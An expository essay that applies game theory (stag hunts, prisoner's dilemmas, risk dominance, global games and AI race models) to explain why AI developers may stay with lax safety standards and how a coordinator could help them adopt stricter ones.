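# Coordination failure over AI safety standards, and the case for a coordinator

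## Safety standards as a coordination problem

A coordination failure over artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards occurs when all developers keep lax safety practices even though each would prefer that all kept strict ones. Developers don't have to be reckless for this to happen; each only has to expect the others to stay lax and see no point in being strict alone. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, provides the tools for studying such situations.

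In the simplest case, two companies, A and B, are building similar AI systems, and each chooses either a high safety standard or a low one. People disagree about what the high standard should contain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a responsible developer as one that tests a system's safety and security while building it, studies its likely social effects before release, and is willing to delay or abandon a system that does not pass. Recent proposals go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities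 so that safety work can keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

All of these take resources. Tests and outside reviews require money and staff, but the delay is usually the greater burden. If the first company to release a new kind of system wins customers, data and talent that latecomers cannot easily win back, then a delay of some months may hurt a company more than the expense of the tests. Askell and colleagues describe how one company can cut its safety work to move faster, leading rivals that expect to fall behind to cut theirs too.

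### A payoff table for two developers

The table below shows each developer's payoff for each combination of choices. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B: high standard | B: low standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A: high standard** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **A: low standard** | 7, 0 | 5, 5 |

The numbers are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and the chance of a disaster. When both companies adopt the high standard, each gets 10, because the systems are safer and neither has lost ground to the other. When both keep the low standard, each gets 5, because they still compete on equal terms but their products are riskier. A company that adopts the high standard alone gets 0, because it pays for the delay and its rival reaches the market first. The rival gets 7, because it has the lead but trusts its system less, in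 an industry where an accident could hurt everyone. The example assumes that the rival's payoff is below 10, meaning that a developer values a lead gained by keeping the low standard less than a safe industry in which it has no lead.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If B adopts the high standard, A gets 10 by doing the same and 7 by keeping the low one, so A adopts it too. The table is symmetric, so B would also adopt it if A did, and "both high" is an equilibrium. If B keeps the low standard, A gets 0 by adopting the high one and 5 by staying low, so A stays low. The same holds for B, so "both low" is also an equilibrium. The mixed outcomes are not equilibria. With A high and B low, A would gain 5 by lowering its standard, and B would gain 3 by raising its own.

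Both developers prefer the equilibrium with a payoff of 10 to the one with a payoff of 5. But in the low-safety equilibrium, where everyone keeps the low standard, neither developer has a reason to switch while its rival stays. Game theorists call this a coordination game, a situation with two or more equilibria in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. A coordination failure occurs when the parties end up in an equilibrium that they all like less than another available one. How sure A must be that B will adopt the high standard before A does better by adopting it too depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order.

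### The stag hunt

This coordination game goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), which describes a group of hunters who can take a deer only if each stays at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases it without a thought for the rest. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns payoffs to the story. A hare is worth 3 whatever the others do, a share of a deer is worth 4, and a hunter who waits for the deer alone gets nothing. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the others hunt, so there are two equilibria, as in the developers' table.

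Unlike Skyrms's hare, which is always worth 3, the low standard is worth 7 against a strict rival and only 5 against a lax one. Skyrms allows for this kind of difference. Someone who hunts hare while the others hunt deer may do a little better because nobody competes with him for the hares, and the game stays essentially the same as long as the effect is small. Skyrms also takes from David Hume the example of neighbours who must drain a shared meadow. Hume thought that two neighbours could easily agree to do it but a thousand could not, since each would have to trust all the others. A standard for a handful of leading AI companies is closer to the case of two neighbours, while one that must also hold for many smaller developers and several governments is closer to the case of a thousand.

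Askell and colleagues made an early application of this kind of reasoning to AI companies. By "cooperate" they mean that a company keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level. It can do so and still compete on everything else, a point that OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research, makes directly. They then list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and these fit the developers' table closely. Trust is A's estimate of the chance that B will adopt. The other four factors are A's own four payoffs:

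- the gain from mutual cooperation (here 10), which should be high;
- the payoff to a company that cooperates alone (here 0), which should not be too painful;
- the payoff to a company that takes advantage of a cooperating rival (here 7), which should be low;
- the payoff when nobody cooperates (here 5), which should also be low.

Companies are more likely to cooperate when the result of everyone being lax is worse, because each then has less to lose by trying the high standard. OpenAI gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. All American nuclear companies stood to suffer from another failure, and after the accident the industry set up its own private inspection body.

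Askell and colleagues call it an open question whether AI companies are in this position, and they assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first. They also cite research finding that latecomers often do better, because they can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes. If that holds for AI, companies lose much less by meeting a high standard than they fear.

### When each developer would gain by breaking the agreement

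If the payoff of a lone low-standard developer rises from 7 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, the low standard becomes each developer's better choice whatever the other does. If B adopts the high standard, A gets 10 by adopting it too and 12 by staying low. If B stays low, A gets 0 by adopting the high standard and 5 by staying low. B faces the same payoffs. "Both low" is now the only equilibrium, although each developer would get 10 instead of 5 if both adopted the high standard. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

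The game stops being a stag hunt when exploiting a cooperator pays as much as mutual cooperation. In one version of the game in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), mutual cooperation pays 3 and the reward for exploiting a cooperator rises in steps from 1 to 5, so the change comes at 3. In the developers' table, it comes at 10. A developer that is certain its rival will cooperate wants to do the same if the reward for cheating is below 10, but has a reason to cheat if the reward is higher.

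The remedy therefore depends on which game the developers are in. In the coordination game, they lack only confidence in each other. Anything that convinces each that the other will adopt the high standard is enough to make both adopt it, and neither then wants to go back. Confidence does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that fully believes its rival's promise still gains 2 by breaking its own. Each knows this about the other, so neither has much reason to believe the promise. A remedy for the prisoner's dilemma has to make the low standard less profitable or remove that option. Askell and colleagues state that every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, while only some of those that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. Designing for the prisoner's dilemma is therefore the cautious course, but it means asking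 for powers that the coordination game does not require.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a coordination game. Skyrms shows this with players who may meet again and who choose either to cheat always or to cooperate until the partner cheats and never again after that. With the payoffs from the developers' table that includes 12, and a 60% chance of another round after each one, two developers that follow the cooperative plan can expect 25 each over the whole series. A developer that always cheats such a partner gets 12 once and 5 in every later round, for an expected total of 19.5, so it does worse than it would by cooperating. But two developers that always cheat can expect 12.5 each, and one that tries the cooperative plan against a constant cheat can expect only 7.5. Mutual cooperation and constant cheating are therefore both equilibria, and cooperation again depends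 on trust.

The argument holds only if rounds resemble each other and developers can see when others cheat. Askell and colleagues point out that very fast progress in AI could make the race more like a single round, even if no company gained a great advantage, and that developers would then have less reason to cooperate. They also say that the payoff for cutting corners can be higher when rivals are close, because a small saving of time can change who is in front, and lower when customers pay less for unsafe products or courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. They think this pressure from customers and courts is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety.

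Their account leaves unclear which game AI companies are playing. They describe the race to the bottom as having "a single equilibrium", which fits the prisoner's dilemma. Later they write that each company expects to benefit from "a better equilibrium", but a one-off prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium. Their definition of a collective action problem covers both games. The difference hardly matters for showing that competition can damage safety, but anyone designing a remedy has to know which game the companies are playing.

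### Five functions of a coordinator

A coordinator is a person or body that helps parties reach a common standard. It can be a government, an industry association, or an outsider whom all the parties trust. Its work divides into five functions, and a single body often performs several of them.

The least demanding option is to announce a standard, so that every party has the same target and knows that the others have it too. In December 2026 the White House published dates it had agreed with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary. For some standards, an announcement is enough.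 OpenAI's example is the USB connector, since a manufacturer that departs from the common design ends up with a product that fits almost nothing. Safety standards don't enforce themselves in this way, because an AI system with poor safety testing still runs on its customers' computers.

A coordinator can also verify what the parties do. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the nuclear industry founded after Three Mile Island, inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants outside evaluators with much the same access as a company's employees to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, an arrangement closer to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the coordination game, such checks directly supply the confidence that the parties lack. In the prisoner's dilemma, they expose a cheat,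 but the cheat keeps its payoff of 12 unless somebody acts on the finding. The White House's auditors provide only weak verification so far because, as Stan notes, they have no deadline for finishing their work.

A coordinator can also collect conditional commitments, which are promises to adopt a standard that take effect only if enough others adopt it too. Treaties that enter into force after a set number of countries ratify them work this way. Suppose a coordinator asks A and B to each sign a promise that binds only if both sign. If B signs, A gets 10 by signing and 5 by refusing, because without A's signature B's promise lapses and both stay low. If B refuses, A gets 5 either way. Signing can never leave A with the 0 that made it hesitate. With 12 in the table, this still works, but only if the promise is truly binding, because each developer would gain by breaking it once it took effect.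 OpenAI made a conditional promise in 2018, to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable general AI first. But the condition was a rival's progress, and no one collected matching promises from other companies.

Some coordinators can change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 for undercutting a strict rival would reduce the 12 to 9, which is less than 10, and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. "Both low" would remain an equilibrium, so the coordinator may still need to make an announcement as well. Restricting access to a market can have the same effect as a fine. Electronics manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, and OpenAI notes that those that complied then had little to fear from those that did not. Coordinators can also offer rewards, such as early access to the newest computing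 hardware, which Askell and colleagues suggest.

A coordinator's strongest function is to decide for the parties. When a medicines regulator forbids the sale of a drug until it has reviewed the trials, manufacturers do not need to trust one another to run them, because selling an untested drug is illegal. An AI regulator with the power to block releases could enforce safety testing in the same way. It would need to judge the tests well, since a mistaken decision would bind every company, but Askell and colleagues doubted in 2019 that regulators, or even the companies themselves, could measure the risks of an AI system well.

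The table shows payoffs only for the developers. Companies that fix prices also solve a collective action problem, but their customers pay more as a result. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about price wars, which hurt the companies involved and mostly benefit consumers. The case for a safety coordinator therefore also has to assume that the standard developers would prefer to share is better for people who have no say in the choice. That assumption is plausible for testing but less obvious for an agreement among leading companies to slow down together.

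### Questions for the evidence

The table shows that a low standard can persist against everyone's wishes, but not how often this happens. That depends on how people behave in real coordination games without help, and on whether larger groups or higher stakes make the worse outcome more likely. The payoffs in AI development matter just as much. If the reward for undercutting a strict rival is closer to 7 than to 12, announcements and inspections might be enough. The payoffs may also differ between companies and states, or change as the technology does.

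The practical effect of each of a coordinator's functions is also uncertain. A public announcement is easy to make, but companies may ignore it. Inspectors may find violations that no one has the authority to punish. Laboratory experiments can test some of these functions one at a time, while other dangerous industries provide a longer record of several usually operating together. For AI, the evidence includes the companies' own statements and what they have done since making them. Some body would also have to hold the coordinator's powers lawfully, and rival companies and rival governments would have to trust it enough to accept its word about one another.

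## Theory of why the worse outcome can win

The developers' table has two equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach. Game theorists have proposed several rules for predicting this. Most of them start from how confident a player must be that the other will aim for the better outcome before it is worth the risk of doing the same.

### The adoption threshold

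Suppose A thinks that B will adopt the high standard with probability p. Let a be the payoff when both adopt (10 in the table), b the payoff to a lone adopter (0), c the payoff to a developer that stays low while its rival adopts (7), and d the payoff when both stay low (5). A expects pa + (1 − p)b from adopting and pc + (1 − p)d from staying low. Adopting is at least as good when

p(a − c) ≥ (1 − p)(d − b),

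which rearranges to

p ≥ (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold, the probability of adoption by the other developer above which A does best to adopt too. Compared with matching its rival, A loses d − b, here 5, if it adopts and its rival doesn't, and a − c, here 3, if its rival adopts and it doesn't. The threshold is therefore 5/(3 + 5), or 5/8. A developer that puts the chance of its rival adopting at 60% expects a payoff of 6 from adopting and 6.2 from not adopting, so it doesn't adopt, even though it thinks its rival probably will and would most prefer that both did.

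Some changes make the high standard more valuable without moving the threshold. Suppose an accident at B's laboratory would also hurt A, so that B's adoption is worth 3 more to A whatever A does. Then a rises to 13 and c to 10, so the difference is still 3. The developers now lose much more by ending up in the low-safety equilibrium, but neither has any more reason to leave it.

### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

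John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) ranks equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every party more, as "both high" does here. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the better bet for a party that has no idea what the other will do, which in a symmetric table with two choices means treating the rival's choices as equally likely. A would then expect 5 from adopting and 6 from staying low, so "both low" is risk-dominant. This holds whenever the adoption threshold is above 1/2. In Skyrms's stag hunt the threshold is 3/4, so hunting hare is risk-dominant too.

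The two rankings do not always conflict. If a lone adopter got 3 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to 2/5, and "both high" would be the better bet as well as the better outcome. The rankings conflict in the developers' table because a company does so badly when it alone is strict.

### Larger groups

Now suppose n developers face the choice. A developer that adopts the high standard gets 10 if all the others adopt it and 0 otherwise. A developer that stays low gets 7 if all the others adopt and 5 otherwise. To adopt, A must therefore be at least 62.5% sure that all the others will. If each of them adopts independently with probability q, the chance that all n − 1 adopt is q to the power n − 1, so q must be at least the (n − 1)th root of 5/8. The middle column of the table shows this minimum q. The last column shows the minimum for a standard that benefits an adopter if at least one other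 developer adopts it.

| Number of developers | Required chance per developer if all must adopt | Required chance per developer if one other adopter is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

With a thousand parties, as in Hume's meadow, the figure in the middle column would be 0.9995. Hume's pessimism about large groups follows from the arithmetic if everyone is needed and decides independently.

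Rivals' decisions are often not independent. If A's five rivals all follow the same market leader, they adopt or refuse together, and A needs to be only 62.5% confident that they will adopt, however many rivals there are. Real groups probably fall between full independence and this case, so the 0.91 for six developers is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

The effect of group size also depends on what partial adoption achieves. If payoffs change linearly with the share of other developers that adopt, the required probability stays at 5/8 whatever the group's size. If a fixed number of adopters is enough, a larger group helps. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) gives the example of a paid online platform for practising a foreign language. Joining is worth 1 if anyone else joins and nothing otherwise, while staying out is worth 0.6. One person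 in seven always joins, one in seven never does, and the rest are undecided. The undecided stay out when the expected number of people is below about 1.07 and join when it is above about 6.4. In between, both outcomes are equilibria, but a little uncertainty about the expected number leaves a single switching point, above which all the undecided join.

A safety standard meant to prevent an accident that would discredit the whole industry may work only if every developer follows it, because one lax company can cause the accident. But a testing standard that large customers come to expect may need only a few big adopters.

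### Small doubts about the payoffs

The theory of global games gives a reason for a developer to treat its rival's choice as a coin toss even when it knows the rival's payoffs almost exactly. In a global game, each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proves that when such a game has two players and two choices, rational players must play the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if the errors in their estimates are vanishingly small.

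Suppose the high standard is worth x more to whoever adopts it than the developers' table shows, because tests turn out cheaper or more useful than expected. The original table is the case x = 0, and a negative x means the standard is worth less. If B adopts with probability p, A gains x + 8p − 5 by adopting instead of staying low. A therefore adopts whatever B does when x is above 5, and stays low whatever B does when x is below −3. If both developers knew x exactly, and knew that the other did, any x between −3 and 5 would allow two equilibria, one where both adopt and one where both stay low.

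But each developer has only an estimate of x, and it thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. If a developer estimates x at −3, its rival's estimate is lower with probability 1/2, in which case the rival certainly stays low. The rival therefore adopts with probability at most 1/2, and adopting is worth at most −3 + 4 − 5 = −4 to the developer. So the developer stays low, and so does one whose estimate is a little above −3. The rival can work this out too, so the range of estimates at which a developer certainly stays low extends a little above −3, and the same argument applies at the new edge. The range keeps growing until x + 4 − 5 reaches zero, at x = 1. The same reasoning works downwards from 5, where a developer thinks its rival will adopt with probability at least 1/2, and it also stops at 1.

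The only rule that survives is to adopt when the estimate is above 1 and stay low when it is below. With x close to 0, as in the original table, both developers stay low even if their estimates are almost perfect, although both would gain from adopting together. The adoption threshold is 1/2 at x = 1, where the risk-dominant equilibrium changes from low to high.

Morris and Shin (2000) work through a similar example with two investors in *Global Games*. Investing together is better than not investing whenever the state of the economy is above 0, but the investors hold back until it reaches 1/2. Morris and Shin point out that players can reach this result without following the whole chain of reasoning. In the version with many investors, each can estimate the state of the economy, assume that every possible share of the others investing is equally likely, and choose the best action accordingly.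 This procedure gives the same answer as the full theory.

The chain starts because the payoffs are not common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two developers can both be sure that x is close to 0, and each can be sure that the other is sure, but at some level of this reasoning they are no longer certain, and the remote possibility that somebody sees x below −3 starts to matter. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) extended this logic to games with more than two choices. It shows that an equilibrium is the only possible outcome if its threshold is lower than a measure of the players' information about one another.

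The rival theories give different predictions for larger groups. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) compares four of them. The numbers here apply its formulas to a hunt that succeeds only if everyone takes part, with a share of the deer worth 1. With two hunters, all four theories predict a deer hunt when a hare is worth less than 1/2. With six, this limit falls to about 0.25 under Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, and to 1/6 under the theory that hunters have private doubts about the payoffs. In that theory, a hunter on the borderline cannot tell how its estimate ranks among the six, so every number of fellow hunters from zero to five is equally likely, and the chance that all five take part is 1/6. The limit is about 0.03 in a theory where every other hunter tosses a coin. The fourth theory keeps it at 1/2 for any number of hunters, which van Damme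 and Carlsson find somewhat counterintuitive. In the other three, the limit falls as the group grows.

Doubts do less damage to cooperation when each player has separate ones than when all players share the same one. In the argument above, all players estimate the same uncertain quantity, so one player's low estimate suggests that the others' are low too. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, separate chance of coming across a tempting hare, as in Rousseau's story, and cooperation can then survive if the distractions are rare enough. With six developers that all have to adopt, and the payoffs of the running table, each could have up to about a 9% chance of dropping out for its own reasons, and the rest would still do best to adopt. Doubts about how dangerous AI systems are, or how long a test will delay a release, look more like the shared kind, while a company's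 doubts about a rival's cash reserves or board look more like the separate kind.

### Trial and error

Another line of theory drops the reasoning about beliefs. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993), different people play a coordination game many times. Each knows only some of what others did in the past, usually chooses the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the group typically spends almost all its time in one equilibrium. In games with two players and two choices, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993) reached the same conclusion with a similar model.

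An example with six developers shows why. Suppose each plays the game in the running table against the other five and cares about its average payoff. Each round, it chooses the best reply to what the others did in the last round, but 5% of the time it does the opposite by mistake. If all six are at the high standard and two make this mistake in the same round, the other four see only three of their five rivals at the high standard. That is 60%, below the 62.5% at which the high standard becomes their best reply, so they switch to the low standard, and within another round all six are low. Returning to the high standard takes five simultaneous mistakes. Four are too few, because each developer that switched by mistake sees only three others at the high standard and switches back. Two or more developers make mistakes in about one round in 31, while five or more do so in about one round in 557,000.

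Over a few years, an industry's starting point probably matters more than which equilibrium is risk-dominant, so the long-run prediction may mean little for a particular industry. On the numbers above, a group that starts at the low standard will in practice stay there, and one that starts at the high standard may keep it for decades if a round lasts a year. In large populations both shifts can take far longer, because many more members must err at once. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's finding that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a group from one equilibrium to another.

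*Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) shows that the prediction depends on people making mistakes about equally often in every situation. If a "mistake" is really an experiment, people who already get the best available payoff have little reason to try something else, while people who get less have good reason to. In the paper's example, the better equilibrium gives a payoff of 8 and the worse one 6, and the threshold for the better one is 0.6. With equal error rates, a large group spends most of its time in the worse equilibrium. The better equilibrium wins if the error rate near it is the ordinary rate raised to a power above 1.5, which turns a rate of 1% into less than 0.1%. Halving the rate would not be enough, because the result concerns the limit in which errors become vanishingly rare.

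If each of the six developers slips only 1% of the time when all are at the high standard, a slide starts about once in 685 rounds. If each experiments 30% of the time when stuck at the low standard, they escape after about 90 rounds on average, so they spend most of their time at the high standard. Bergin and Lipman prove that, with suitable error rates, any resting point of the process without errors can become the long-run outcome. The learning rule matters too. In a 1996 model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, players copy whoever did best instead of working out a best reply, and the better equilibrium can win. Trial and error therefore favours the low standard only if developers at the high standard drift away from it about as readily as developers at the low standard try something better.

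### Waiting for another company to move first

In the theory so far, the developers choose at the same moment, but in practice one company can move first while the others watch. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1985) studied firms that share an old technical standard and can each switch permanently to a new one. Each firm benefits more from a standard when more of the other firms use it. Farrell and Saloner asked whether an industry could stay with the old standard even though every firm would prefer that all switched.

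The worse outcome cannot win if the firms know one another's preferences. In the developers' table, A can adopt first, and B then does best to follow, so A gets 10 instead of 5. The same reasoning works with more firms. The last firm would switch if all the others had, so the second-to-last can count on it and switches too, and so on back to the first.

The argument breaks down when each firm knows only its own preferences. A very keen firm switches first without knowing whether others will follow, and a firm that dislikes the new standard never switches. Firms in between would follow but are not keen enough to start. If every firm is of this middle kind, none of them switches. Farrell and Saloner call this result excess inertia. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B would follow. Switching first is worth 4 on average, since A gets 10 if B follows and 0 if it does not. Staying put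 is worth at least 5. If B thinks the same about A, both wait, although each would have followed the other.

This can happen even if the firms' beliefs are accurate. Perhaps 60% of firms like B really would refuse, and these two were a willing pair with no way of knowing it. In global games, the low standard wins because each developer is slightly unsure what the standard is worth and what its rival believes about that. The developers here are instead unsure whether their rival wants the standard at all, though each knows what it is worth to itself.

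A later paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986), finds another source of delay. When an industry can switch only gradually, the first firms to switch bear more than their share of the temporary costs of incompatibility. But the paper also finds that an industry can switch too readily, because firms that adopt the new standard leave users of the old one stranded.

Matching a rival's safety standard brings no automatic benefit, unlike adopting a common connector, but the argument about moving first doesn't depend on one. It requires only that a rival would rather follow the first mover than exploit it. That holds when a developer that alone keeps the low standard gets 7. If it gets 12, as in the prisoner's dilemma, B would not follow A. A would know this, so neither would move first, even with perfect information.

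### The argument for the better outcome

Many game theorists find it odd to predict that rational people will settle for an outcome they all dislike when a better equilibrium is available. If A and B could talk, they would quickly agree on "both high". Each can foresee that agreement, so perhaps they can act on it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson trace this argument to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. Harsanyi and Selten accepted a version of the argument in 1988 and ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, although they knew the justification was questionable.

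Van Damme and Carlsson object that the argument comes close to assuming that the players already think as a group. They ask readers to imagine a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both can see that they do well if both accept. But accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger. Harsanyi later gave up the priority of payoff dominance. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses this to estimate how likely each equilibrium is, and picks the most likely one.

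Schelling's other contribution was the focal point, a solution that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was Grand Central Terminal at noon. The station's only advantage over a library as a meeting place is that it is better known.

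The high standard could be a focal point for the same reason, since it is the only choice that leads to everyone's favourite outcome. But a developer that adopts the high standard in vain gets 0 when it could have had 5, whereas someone who waits in vain at Grand Central is no worse off than someone who waits in vain at the library. The low standard may also stand out more because it is what everyone does now.

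The argument for the better outcome is therefore most convincing when a lone adopter loses little, when there are few developers or only some of them are needed, and when they are choosing a standard for a new kind of system that has no established practice. They also need to be confident that their rivals see the payoffs as they do. Two developers that start with 50% confidence in each other only have to reach 63%. Six independent developers that all need one another would have to reach 91%, with only the appeal of the better outcome to persuade them.

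## Models of AI development and when the problem is one of coordination

The developers' table uses invented payoffs. Several researchers have built models of AI competition that derive the payoffs from assumptions about the value of winning, the speed a developer gains by cutting corners, and the risk of disaster. Some of these models produce a coordination game and others a prisoner's dilemma. In still other cases, the developers do not want an agreement.

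### Racing for a single prize

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that appeared in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

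Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing to a rival. But the cut also adds a risk of ε/n of disaster in races the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and µ = e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

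Each of the two teams would expect 1/2 at full safety, but they get only 1/4. Full safety is not an equilibrium because each team would gain by cutting safety a little. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting, so that µ is at least en, full safety is the only symmetric equilibrium. Trust makes no difference in either case, since the teams never have two equilibria to choose between.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies how the length of the race matters. A safe developer needs W steps to reach a prize B. An unsafe developer works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Each step also brings a small benefit, which matters little if the race is short and the prize is large.

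Two safe developers share the prize after W steps, so each earns B/2W per step. Two unsafe ones finish in W/s steps and each keep their half with probability 1 − p, so each earns s(1 − p)B/2W. Both are therefore better off safe when s(1 − p) is below 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, the risk has to be above 1/3. But an unsafe developer that faces a safe rival takes the whole prize. The table shows the payoffs at this speed (s = 1.5), scaled so that two safe developers get 1 each.

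| Risk of a setback | Each gets if both are unsafe | Unsafe developer gets against a safe rival | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 2.40 | Both prefer unsafe development |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Coordination game, adoption threshold 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Coordination game, adoption threshold 0.43 |

In Han and colleagues' model, developers imitate whoever does better. Safe development spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 here, the point at which safety becomes risk-dominant. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, all developers would prefer that everyone develop safely, but unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think regulation is useful only within it.

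The dilemma zone contains two problems. Up to a risk of 2/3 (in general, 1 − 1/(2s)), a developer with a safe rival earns more by being unsafe, which makes this part a prisoner's dilemma. From 2/3 to 0.78, mutual safety is an equilibrium, but being safe is the worse bet for a developer that is unsure what its rival will do. Confidence that the rival will be safe would be enough to solve the problem only in this narrow upper part.

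Han and colleagues warn that safety rules would reduce welfare when the risk is below 1/3, but they measure welfare by the developers' own average payoff. In a long race, the benefits at each step outweigh the distant prize, and safe development spreads even at a risk of 0.6, where unsafe development prevails in a short race. Experimenters have since put people into similar races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development has a higher payoff in every round, but its accumulated risk can leave everyone worse off.

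### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the others. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

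There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters happen, may increase as the firm moves further above the threshold. If development pauses, existing systems remain dangerous until the threshold rises to their level.

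Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at the rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms discount future profits at a rate r. Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans:

- **Racing:** both firms always go at full speed.
- **Pacing:** firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance at speed g. If they are level but slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best time to stop and wait.

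One of their numerical examples has α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. If a unit of time is ten years, a racing firm's own progress adds 20% a year to its profits and a racing rival's progress subtracts 10%. Profits therefore grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace at half speed. The firms discount the future at 30% a year. Suppose also that the hazard jumps to a constant h per year above the threshold.

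For two firms that start level on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + h), where h is the yearly hazard. That is 5 years of profit if there is no risk, but only 3.45 at a hazard of 9%. The two plans are worth the same at a hazard of 5%, which equals the yearly growth the firms give up by pacing. In general, both firms prefer pacing when the hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β).

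This condition compares two outcomes that the firms can only reach together. It does not settle which of them is an equilibrium.

Suppose both firms are pacing and one starts to race. Its rival sees this and races too, so the first firm gains no lasting lead and gets only the value of joint racing. If joint pacing is worth more, the firm has no reason to start racing. Joint pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at the same 5% hazard at which the firms start to prefer it to joint racing, but only because the rival responds at once.

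Now suppose both firms are racing. If they are level, one firm slowing down alone does not reduce the risk, because its rival stays above the threshold. A firm with a small lead can reduce the risk for a while by staying at the threshold until its rival catches up. But because the rival does not slow down too, the leader loses 10% a year in growth, twice what it would lose if both slowed down. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches (1 − g)α, or 10% a year.

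| Hazard per year | What both firms prefer | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Pacing | Racing and pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing | Pacing only |

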